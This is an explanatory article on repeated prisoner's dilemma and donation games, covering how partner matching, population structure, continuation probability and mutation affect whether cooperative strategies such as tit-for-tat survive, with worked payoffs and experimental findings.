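# Partner matching and population structure in repeated games: when cooperative strategies survive

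## What is a repeated game, and what does it mean for cooperation to survive?

In a repeated game, players face the same kind of choice again and again, so they can base their behaviour on what happened before. Economists and biologists use repeated games to study cooperation, especially why anyone would help someone else when they would be better off refusing. Whether cooperation survives depends a lot on who meets whom. Two shopkeepers who trade every week can reward and punish each other in ways that two travellers at a bus station cannot. Partner matching refers to how players come together from round to round, and population structure refers to which members of a population can meet, or copy, which others.

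### The donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the problem, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

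| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 (b − c) | −1 (−c) |
| Player defects | 3 (b) | 0 |

Defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so in a single meeting neither has a selfish reason to cooperate. If both follow this reasoning, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would each have earned by cooperating.

### Repetition

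Playing several rounds does not by itself lead rational players to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, they both defect in it because neither can be punished later. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) points out that rational players can cooperate only if the number of rounds is uncertain.

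Theorists therefore assume a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that there will be another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or 5 when δ = 0.8. The expected number of remaining rounds never falls, so a pair that has reached round 20 still expects five, counting that one. In the laboratory, Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had a computer draw a number from 1 to 100 after every round and continued the game if it was 90 or lower, for an expected length of ten rounds. δ can also represent patience, because a player who expects to play forever but values each round at 80% of the one before adds up payoffs in the same way.

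### Five strategies

A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every possible history. Five simple strategies recur in the literature. AllD always defects and AllC always cooperates. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates in the first round, then repeats its own last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected.

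The table shows how each plays against a partner whose six moves are fixed in advance.

| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | D | C | D | C | C | |
| AllD | D | D | D | D | D | D | 12 |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C | C | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C | 8 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 10 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | C | 8 |

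AllD earns the most here because this partner does not react to anything. Conditional strategies can do better than AllD only when the partner's later moves depend on the player's earlier ones.

They also differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first answers the retaliation, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again after such a mistake. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly. The victim switches to defection while the player who slipped keeps defecting, so both earn 0 and then switch back to cooperation. But win-stay lose-shift does worse than tit-for-tat against AllD. It tries cooperation again after each round of mutual defection and so loses 1 every other round, whereas tit-for-tat loses 1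 only once.

### Matching rules

A matching rule determines who plays whom in each round. Under partner matching, the same two players stay together for the whole game, and under stranger matching, everyone gets a new partner each round. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, trace the labels to a 1988 experiment on contributions to a common pool. "Partners" stayed in one group of five for ten rounds, while twenty "Strangers" formed new groups of five after each round. In the comparisons they collected, Partners contributed more in five, Strangers in four, and neither in four, so the labels alone do not predict behaviour. However, those were group games of a set length, so they are a poor guide to pairs with no known last round.

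When players are paired at random each round, the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is lower than the chance that play continues. If the chance of continuing, δ, is 0.8, a player in a fixed pair has an 80% chance of facing the current partner in the next round. With random pairing in a group of 14, the larger group size in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, that chance is 0.8 × 1/13, or about 6%.

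Matching arrangements also differ in what players know about their partners, which limits whom they can punish. In Duffy and Ochs's fixed pairs, players did not know each other's names, but they knew their partner stayed the same and remembered what that partner had done. Under anonymous matching, players get new partners, cannot tell whom they face and do not know what that person did before. Under intermediate arrangements, players learn something about a new partner's record. Duffy and Ochs use the economist Michihiro Kandori's distinction between personal enforcement, where the victim stops cooperating with the cheater, and community enforcement, where people whom the cheater never harmed do so.

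Players can sometimes choose their partners, but in most of the basic models a rule assigns them and nobody can refuse. Outside the laboratory, people often walk away from a bad partner. Adding that option to a model changes the threats players can make.

The last choice is the pool from which partners come. In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet, and to imitate, everyone else. A model can instead restrict meetings to neighbours in a network or members of a group. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod argue in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes* that such restrictions can sustain cooperation that would otherwise break down. One way they can do this is through assortment, in which cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

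Rand and Nowak (2013), in *Human Cooperation*, define an interaction structure by how individuals meet to receive payoffs and also by how they compete to reproduce. These patterns can differ, so a farmer may exchange help only with next-door neighbors but copy the methods of any successful farmer in the valley.

### How strategies spread

In evolutionary models, each individual has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. This can happen because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others imitate them. Unlike some theories, these models don't assume that players calculate.

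For reproduction, a common model is the Moran process. At each step one randomly chosen individual dies, and the offspring of another takes the empty place, with better-paid individuals more likely to be the parent. For imitation, Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses pairwise comparison. A player looks at a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

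1 / (1 + exp[−β(π_R − π_F)/2]),

where π_R is the role model's payoff, π_F is the player's own, and β measures how strongly payoffs matter. (The 2 applies when each player picks one co-player per period, as in most of Nowak's simulations.) With β = 1, the chance of copying is 50% if the payoffs are equal and about 73% if the role model earned 2 more. Players therefore sometimes copy people who did worse. Occasionally a player takes up a random strategy instead, which modellers call mutation whether the process is biological or cultural.

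In a very large population, chance averages out and the replicator equation describes the change:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

Here x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, f_i is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less.

### Four meanings of "survive"

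The survival of a cooperative strategy can mean any of four things, and a strategy can survive in one sense but not another. The expected total payoffs for three of the strategies, under partner matching with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, illustrate the difference. For example, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round over an expected five rounds, for an expected total of 10.

| Player's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against AllC | Against AllD |
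|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| AllC | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| AllD | 3 | 15 | 0 |

A strategy is a **Nash equilibrium** if, when everyone else uses it, no single player can gain by switching to another. Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium in this example because a player who switches to AllD among tit-for-tat players cuts their total from 10 to 3, and no other plan earns more than 10. This would fail if another round were too unlikely. AllD is also a Nash equilibrium, since a lone cooperator among defectors only loses. Cooperation can therefore last once everyone expects it, but players may not come to expect it in the first place. García and van Veelen note that the repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, some cooperative and some not.

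The equilibrium test also doesn't check how players respond to situations that never arise. When everyone plays tit-for-tat without error, nobody has to retaliate, so the test does not check whether retaliating would be worthwhile. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies artificial agents that learn by trial and error and explore occasionally, so every situation comes up. Among these agents, AllD, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can be stable, but tit-for-tat never is. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same after every outcome, so a learner has no reason to cooperate after some outcomes and defect after others, as tit-for-tat requires.

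**Resisting rare invaders.** Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition. Let E(S,T) be the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either E(S,S) > E(T,S), or the two are equal and E(S,T) > E(T,T). A rare newcomer therefore either does worse than the residents against residents, or ties with them there and does worse than they do against newcomers. Tit-for-tat meets this condition against AllD because it earns 10 against itself, while AllD earns only 3 against it. It does not meet the condition against AllC because all four payoffs are 10, so AllC is a neutral mutant that selection neither favours nor removes. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can beat it, though some may tie with it.

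Ties matter because a mutant that earns the same as everyone else can spread by chance and open the way for a second mutant that the original population would have resisted. This is called an indirect invasion. Suppose AllC drifts to three quarters of a tit-for-tat population. A rare AllD player now averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 15 = 12, while everyone else earns about 10, so defection spreads. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, and García and van Veelen report that, with enough repetition, every Nash equilibrium can be invaded indirectly. AllD also has neutral mutants, such as a player who defects first and then copies its partner, since this player behaves exactly like AllD in a population of defectors.

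A strategy that can persist when common may still fail to spread when rare. If games have five expected rounds and 1% of a large, well-mixed population plays tit-for-tat while the rest play AllD, tit-for-tat players average 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89 and defectors 0.03, so tit-for-tat dies out. If tit-for-tat starts at 20%, the averages are 1.2 and 0.6, so it spreads. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) lists this dependence on the starting point as one of four possible outcomes when two strategies compete under the replicator equation. In the other three, the newcomer dies out, takes over, or settles into a lasting mixture with the resident. The same paper has a simulation in which 1% of tit-for-tat players overwhelm 99% of defectors. This is consistent with the calculation above because the result depends on the length of the game. With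 100 expected rounds instead of five, tit-for-tat players at 1% would average 1.01 and defectors 0.03.

In a finite population with mutation, no strategy lasts forever, so the useful measure of survival is how much of the time each strategy prevails. Calculating this starts with the probability of fixation, which means that one strategy takes over the whole population. In a population of N, a single mutant with no advantage or disadvantage reaches fixation with probability 1/N. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated these probabilities for 100 players in infinitely long games with occasional errors. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors took over with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01, because a second sometimes appeared by chance and the two could then benefit from each other, although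 one alone had no advantage.

Tit-for-tat then lost its gains to AllC players, who always cooperate and so avoid the retaliation that errors set off. Defectors (AllD) then replaced AllC. Over the whole cycle, AllD was the prevailing strategy 61.9% of the time. Baek and colleagues allowed only four strategies in that calculation, each responding only to the partner's last move. When they let players also respond to their own last move, and cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly, win-stay lose-shift became the most common strategy at 26.0%, against 10.9% for AllD. When cooperating reduced the payoff more, win-stay lose-shift fell to 7.8% and AllD rose to 26.6%.

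These shares depend heavily on how often new strategies appear. Baek and colleagues assumed that mutations are very rare. Nowak simulated 1,000 players under strong selection, in donation games where the cost is high relative to the benefit. When fewer than one update in 10,000 was a mutation, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. When 0.5% to 5% of updates were mutations, it cooperated nearly all the time. With frequent mutation, reciprocators who can break up a population of defectors appear sooner. In a large population, frequent mutation also maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards AllC. Nowak nevertheless describes cooperation as "never fully stable".

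## When does defection win among strangers?

Defection always wins in a well-mixed population, where players meet at random, if each meeting is a one-off. Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates, and each cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with b. Everyone has a chance x of meeting a cooperator, so everyone receives bx on average, but only cooperators give up c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors average 3x.

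| Share of cooperators (x) | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Defectors are always ahead by exactly c. Putting that gap into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x),

which is negative for every mix of the two strategies, so cooperation declines from any starting point. With c = 1, a population of 99% cooperators falls to 50% after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. The benefit b does not appear in the equation. Raising it from 3 to 300 would make cooperation far more valuable to the population without slowing its decline. Defectors lose out in the end too, because they run out of people to exploit. Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, describes the same outcome for the prisoner's dilemma in general: with random partners, defectors drive cooperators to extinction.

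In a small population of N players, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators widens from c to c + b/(N − 1), because a cooperator cannot be paired with itself and so meets fewer cooperators on average than a defector does. With four players, b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 2 instead of 1.

### Three kinds of stranger

A strategy is dominant if it earns more than any other, whatever the other players do. Defection is dominant in a one-off meeting, but "stranger" can also mean a partner who may come back.

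| Partner | Can the partner retaliate directly? | Can the defection come back through others? | Is defection dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never met again, even through others | No | No | Yes |
| Met again but not recognised | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Met again rarely, but recognised | Yes, if they meet | Yes | Not necessarily |

A player's defection can come back to her through others. If Ann defects against Bob, Bob may then defect against Carol, and Carol against Ann, even if Ann never meets Bob again. To rule this out, Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, used a "turnpike" schedule, in which nobody meets a partner twice and a player's past partners never meet each other.

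Players who cannot recognise returning partners cannot direct tit-for-tat or grim trigger at whoever cheated them. They can still cooperate less with everyone, and if enough of that reaction reaches the defector, defecting no longer gives a higher payoff. Repeated random matching can therefore sustain cooperation under some conditions. Players who recognise each other but rarely meet can retaliate directly, though the threat is weak. Anonymity or rare meetings alone therefore do not make defection dominant.

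People respond to these differences. Ghidoni and colleagues had 218 participants in the Netherlands play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new pairing each round. In groups of four, where the chance of facing the same partner in the next round was one in three, participants cooperated 30% of the time. The rate was 16% in groups of six, where the chance was one in five, and 18% under the turnpike schedule. The groups of four were already about 20 percentage points more cooperative in the first round, so participants seem to have anticipated that their choices could affect how others treated them later. The gap disappeared in the last round, when choices could no longer have this effect.

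Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, found something similar with 180 students in Florida, who decided in pairs how much to contribute to a common pool. Students who knew they would never meet the same person twice were about 30 percentage points more likely to contribute nothing than students re-paired at random by a computer. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

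### A known last round

A known last round undoes cooperation even between fixed partners, through step-by-step reasoning called backward induction. Suppose two tit-for-tat players know that they will play ten rounds. Each earns 20. A player who switches to defection in round 10 earns 21. If both do this, each earns 18, and either can get 19 by defecting from round 9 onwards. If both do that, each earns 16, and defecting from round 8 yields 17. At each step, the first player to defect a round earlier gains 1, but once the other follows, both have 2 less than before. This continues until both defect in all ten rounds and earn nothing.

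Backward induction also works when the length is uncertain but has a known maximum. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) gives the formal result that AllD is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which each player's plan is a best reply after every possible history. Evolution can produce the same unravelling without any reasoning by the players. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* describes how a variant of tit-for-tat that defects in the last round can displace the original, and can then be displaced by a variant that defects in the last two rounds.

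For rational players, the argument holds only if each is sure that the other will follow it too. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore cooperation in the early rounds. Suppose a player believes that the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and AllD otherwise. Over ten rounds, AllD earns 3 against tit-for-tat and 0 against AllD. Playing tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defecting earns 21 against tit-for-tat and −1 against AllD, so it is better than AllD if p is above 1/19, or about 5%.

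In experiments, cooperation unravels, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants in total. In two-round games, first-round cooperation was close to zero. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose with experience, as people learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. Once they had learned this, the first defection came earlier from one game to the next.

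Mao and colleagues ran the longest test, which Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Over twenty weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games. The first defection came earlier in the games as the experiment went on, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount.

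### Why universal defection is always an equilibrium

Removing the known last round allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. AllD remains a Nash equilibrium under every matching rule that does not depend on players' strategies. Suppose everyone else plays AllD. A player who switches strategy cannot change whom they meet, because matching does not depend on strategy, or how those partners behave, because AllD defects regardless of history. Each time the player cooperates, they lose 1 and gain nothing, so they do best by never cooperating.

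The proof does not depend on the continuation probability, population size or what players know about each other, and it holds for fixed pairs and neighbours in a network as well as for random strangers. A longer game can even increase the loss from unconditional cooperation. A lone AllC player among defectors loses 5 in total when δ = 0.8 and 100 when δ = 0.99. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium even when repetition and reputation make cooperation a second one.

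The argument fails if cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* gives the general condition: rare cooperators can invade if their average payoff, in the groups they are actually in, exceeds what defectors earn among defectors. Under random matching, a rare cooperator almost always meets defectors and earns −1, while defectors earn 0. But if cooperators' offspring stay close together, even rare cooperators may have cooperative partners.

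### Do people defect with strangers?

Many people cooperate even in a single anonymous meeting. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,609 people through the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played one of eight versions of the game once, for money. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the version. In a separate study, students at the University of Nottingham played all eight versions without learning any results in between, and their cooperation rates ranged from 28% to 49%.

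One of the eight versions is close to a donation game with a benefit about four times the cost. In that version, 61% of the online participants and 49% of the students cooperated, although a player who cared only about money would have defected.

People cooperated more when they had more to gain from cooperating together. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. When mutual defection paid 200, an average of about 59% of the online participants cooperated, compared with about 52% when it paid 400. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) had found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games in 96 earlier studies. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed her data and found no clear effect of risk in the 36 games that met the standard conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Their own experiments also showed no effect, and are the better test because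 they changed risk while holding the other incentives constant.

Cooperation falls when people play many strangers in a row. In a 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller, participants played 200 one-shot games with changing partners, and fewer than 30% of choices in the last ten games were cooperative. Ghidoni and colleagues found 18% cooperation under their turnpike schedule, which is also well below the rates for people who play only once, although the payoffs and participants differed.

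### Partners and Strangers

If people cooperate partly to influence others' future behaviour, they should cooperate more in a fixed group than in one that keeps changing. Andreoni (1988) tested this in *Why Free Ride?* with a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each member of a group of five received 50 tokens per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they put into the common pool paid half a cent to each of the five members, 2.5 cents in all. Contributing nothing was therefore dominant in a single round, though the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

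The 30 Partners gave an average of 16.6 tokens over ten rounds and the 40 Strangers gave 20.7, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Both groups started at about 25 tokens. In the last round, Partners gave 5.8 and Strangers 12.2, and 70% of Partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5% of Strangers.

In the second of his two sessions, Andreoni then unexpectedly announced that the game would start again. Partners returned to almost exactly their round 1 contributions. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. If contributions had declined only because people were learning that they earn more by giving nothing, a restart should not have raised them.

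Croson's *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) repeated the experiment with groups of four and found the opposite. Partners gave roughly 4 to 5 more tokens out of 25 than Strangers did. The restart again had a larger effect on Partners.

The later comparisons that Andreoni and Croson reviewed were almost evenly split, but Botelho and colleagues give reasons to doubt much of the evidence that Strangers give more. Andreoni's test treated each person's ten decisions as independent. When Botelho and colleagues accounted for the links between them, they found no overall difference in his data, whereas Croson's result held up. They also dispute two other comparisons that the review had counted as higher giving by Strangers. One of these rested on averages of 3.71 and 3.46 tokens out of 9, a gap that chance could easily produce. They find Keser and van Winden's study of 160 participants more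 convincing. In that study, Partners gave 4.5 tokens out of 10 and Strangers gave 1.9. On balance, fixed groups probably contribute more, though not in every experiment.

Strangers in these experiments also often met again. With groups of five drawn at random from twenty people, a player had about a 65% chance of being with at least one current group member again in the next round, without knowing it. Ghidoni and colleagues compared 23 versions of these changing-group experiments. Where any given group member had more than a one-in-five chance of returning in the next round, the share of tokens people contributed was about 14 percentage points higher than in the other versions.

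### Why people cooperate with strangers

Some people cooperate because they misunderstand the game. Andreoni and Croson describe a 1995 experiment in which Andreoni paid some participants according to how their earnings ranked against others'. Giving could not improve a player's rank, so anyone who still gave was probably confused. By this measure, at least a third of cooperation came from confusion and at least 43% from a taste for cooperating. Many participants seemed to understand the incentives well before they stopped giving. They first tried to get others to cooperate, and gave up when that failed.

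Social preferences could explain much of the rest. If a player values each unit their partner receives at w times a unit of their own, cooperating in the donation game changes the player's satisfaction by 3w − 1, so cooperation is worthwhile even in a single meeting whenever w is above one third. Ghidoni and colleagues measured such weights beforehand by asking participants to divide money. Participants who cared more about someone poorer than themselves were more likely to cooperate.

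Simple altruism of this kind does not depend on what the partner does, but people's choices seem to depend on what they expect the partner to do. Among people who played Gächter and colleagues' game once, those who thought their partner was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves. This fits a preference for returning cooperation, although cooperators may simply assume that others are like them. Croson, in *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, likewise found that contributions to public goods fit reciprocity better than altruism or commitment. Some people also pass on to others the treatment they receive, which is called generalised reciprocity. Under the turnpike schedule, participants were more likely to cooperate if their last partner had done so, although they would never meet that person again.

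Habit may also explain why people cooperate with strangers. Andreoni and Croson mention the proposal that people are so used to repeated dealings, or so well adapted to them by evolution, that they treat even strangers as lasting partners. (A different evolutionary explanation appeals to rivalry between groups.) Habit cannot fully explain the cooperation, because participants cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again. Cooperation falls over many one-shot games, as it would if people were slowly unlearning a habit, or if they cooperated only when others did and gave up after meeting enough defectors. The decline therefore does not show which explanation is right.

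## How likely must another meeting with the same partner be?

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can resist defectors if the chance of meeting the same partner again is greater than c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In the running example, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance must be greater than one in three.

### The threshold for a fixed pair

Suppose a player's partner uses tit-for-tat. Each time she cooperates, she loses c now and gains b in the next round, if there is one. Each act of cooperation therefore adds δb − c to her expected total. She does best by cooperating in every round if δ is greater than c/b, and by never cooperating if it is smaller. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, each act adds 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. Over an expected five rounds, a player who always cooperates gets 3 + 5 × 1.4 = 10, while one who always defects gets only the 3 from the first round.

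Grim trigger has the same threshold. A player who defects against it from the start earns b once and nothing afterwards, while two cooperators each earn b − c for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Cooperation pays more if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b,

which simplifies to δ > c/b. No strategy can threaten anything worse, because a player who always defects never earns less than 0. When δ is below c/b, selfish players therefore cannot keep up mutual cooperation in every round, whatever strategies they use.

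Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in whether a player would want to carry out the punishment. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, cooperating is still worth 1.4 each time, so a selfish player would rather forgive than retaliate. Under grim trigger, a player whose partner has switched to permanent defection can only lose by cooperating, so the threat is credible.

### How many reciprocators does it take to start?

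A δ above the threshold protects tit-for-tat once it is common, but a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors still loses. Suppose a share x of a large, well-mixed population plays tit-for-tat and the rest play AllD. Their average payoffs are

- tit-for-tat: x(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − x)c
- AllD: xb

Setting these equal gives the share at which tit-for-tat breaks even:

x* = c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call this share the invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). Tit-for-tat spreads through the whole population if it starts above the barrier and dies out if it starts below. With b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier falls quickly as games get longer.

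| Continuation probability (δ) | Expected rounds | Share of tit-for-tat needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

A smaller share is enough if tit-for-tat players cluster together and so meet each other more often than chance would allow.

### The one-third rule

In a finite population, luck can carry a few tit-for-tat players over the barrier. Nowak and colleagues calculated how likely this is under the Moran process. If a single tit-for-tat player appears among N − 1 defectors, the probability that its descendants take over is

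ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1 and each product over i from 1 to k. Here fᵢ is the fitness of a tit-for-tat player, and gᵢ that of a defector, when i individuals play tit-for-tat. Selection favours the takeover if ρ is larger than 1/N, the probability for a neutral mutant. In a large population where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, Nowak and colleagues proved that this happens when the invasion barrier is below one third.

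The fraction comes from how the formula weights the stages of a takeover. The ratio gᵢ/fᵢ appears in N − i of the products, so early stages count more than late ones. When a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, the payoff gap between the strategies has a weight proportional to 1 − x. The average of x under these weights is one third. Because the gap changes linearly with x, selection favours the takeover if tit-for-tat players out-earn defectors when they make up a third of the population.

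In the running example, δ must be above 0.6, so a value of 0.8 satisfies the rule. The population also needs at least five members, because in a smaller one, a player who helps a partner helps a large share of its competitors. With four players, games would have to last more than 5.5 rounds on average.

Very large populations cause a different difficulty, because tit-for-tat players must spread against selection until they reach the barrier. A barrier of 12.5% is 13 individuals in a population of 100 but 1,250 in a population of 10,000. Nowak and colleagues found that populations of intermediate size are therefore best for starting cooperation. Even in those populations, any one mutant is unlikely to take over, since ρ only has to exceed 1/N for selection to favour it.

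### When partners change but players recognise each other

Suppose N players get new partners at random each round, but each player remembers how every other player has treated them. Players use grim trigger towards each person separately, so someone who cheats Bob loses only Bob's cooperation.

Cheating Bob saves c today. The game then lasts another δ/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and Bob is the partner in one out of every N − 1 of them. Each of those meetings would have been worth b − c to the cheater and is now worth nothing. Cooperation therefore holds if

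δ / ((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ c/(b − c).

The left side is the expected number of further meetings with Bob. With b = 3 and c = 1, the right side is one half.

| Population (N) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 51 |

At δ = 0.8, cooperation holds in populations of up to nine. For each extra person, the game must last half a round longer for cooperation to hold.

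These figures are all equivalent to the threshold for a fixed pair. The probability that two players who have just met will ever meet again is δ/(δ + (1 − δ)(N − 1)), and in every row of the table it equals c/b, or one third. A large population therefore doesn't rule out cooperation by itself, as long as people deal with each other for long enough, but in a group of 101 each player also has to keep track of 100 others.

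The required probability of meeting again would be lower if people other than the victim also punished the cheater. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of such models, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that how much cooperation is possible depends on what people know and what rewards and punishments they can use, as well as on who meets whom.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

The thresholds so far set tit-for-tat against AllD alone. Adding AllC makes tit-for-tat vulnerable at any δ.

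AllC can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players because both earn 10 in the running example. Once AllC players make up more than 7/12 of the population, or 58%, a rare defector averages more than 10 and defection spreads. In general, defectors can invade a cooperative population once the share of tit-for-tat falls below c/(δb). Longer games help only a little, since even as δ approaches 1, defectors can invade once AllC passes two thirds.

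An AllC player loses 5 to each defector and a tit-for-tat player loses 1, so AllC declines first. Once AllC is gone, the tit-for-tat players can drive the defectors out again if enough of them remain, but AllD takes over if they are below the invasion barrier of 12.5%.

A population of defectors can be invaded indirectly in the same way. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* starts its example with a neutral mutant, suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. A second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. With δ = 0.8, the second mutant loses 1.8 on average against AllD but earns 7 against suspicious tit-for-tat, because the two cooperate from the second round onwards. The second mutant can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 20% of the population.

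Mistakes make a population more likely to lose tit-for-tat. After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players retaliate in turn, and while this lasts they average 1 per round instead of 2. When tit-for-tat plays AllC, cooperation resumes almost at once. AllC therefore has an advantage over tit-for-tat where there are no defectors.

Mistakes can also protect other strategies. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018), note that indirect invasions through neutral mutants are always possible if players never make mistakes. When players do make mistakes, strategies that normally behave alike act differently, so their payoffs may no longer be equal. But in a finite population, a mutant with a slight disadvantage can still spread by chance.

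García and van Veelen checked how often indirect invasions happen in simulations with δ = 0.75 and the payoffs of the running example, each raised by 1. Strategies were simple programs of any length, and mutations added, removed or changed parts of them. Populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of these transitions in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. More complex strategies would not end the cycles, because the mathematical result covers every deterministic strategy.

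Tit-for-tat's reputation owes much to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which it had the highest average score. As Hilbe and colleagues point out, it did not beat any opponent head to head. A strategy's success depends on which others are present. For example, a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it.

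### Frequent mutation can keep cooperation going

If no strategy lasts forever, the important questions are how long cooperation lasts and how quickly it returns. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak studied this in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), using a population of 100 players and three strategies: AllD, AllC and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. The cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit. Almost everyone defected almost all the time when fewer than about 0.4% of updates were mutations, but about 90% of moves were cooperative when that share was between 2.5% and 6%.

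Frequent mutation supplies new reciprocators. It also keeps a few defectors in the population, so tit-for-tat and AllC no longer earn the same. If 2% of the population defects in the running example, a tit-for-tat player averages 0.08 more than an AllC player. This small advantage opposes the drift towards AllC. Tkadlec and colleagues argue that frequent mutation is realistic, because people in experiments try new strategies far more often than the usual models assume.

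In Nowak's simulations of August 2026, cooperation stayed high even when its cost was 99.7% of the benefit. The simulations rest on different assumptions from García and van Veelen's work, which may be why the result seems hard to reconcile with their cycles.

| | García and van Veelen | Nowak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 500 to 1,000 in the runs shown | 1,000 or more for the main result |
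| Mutations | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 in most runs |
| New strategies | Small changes to an existing one | Drawn afresh, with a bias towards extreme responses |
| Strategies | Deterministic, any length of memory | Probabilistic, memory of one or two rounds |
| Mistakes | None | At least 1 in 10,000 moves |
| Length of game | 4 rounds on average | Unlimited in most runs |

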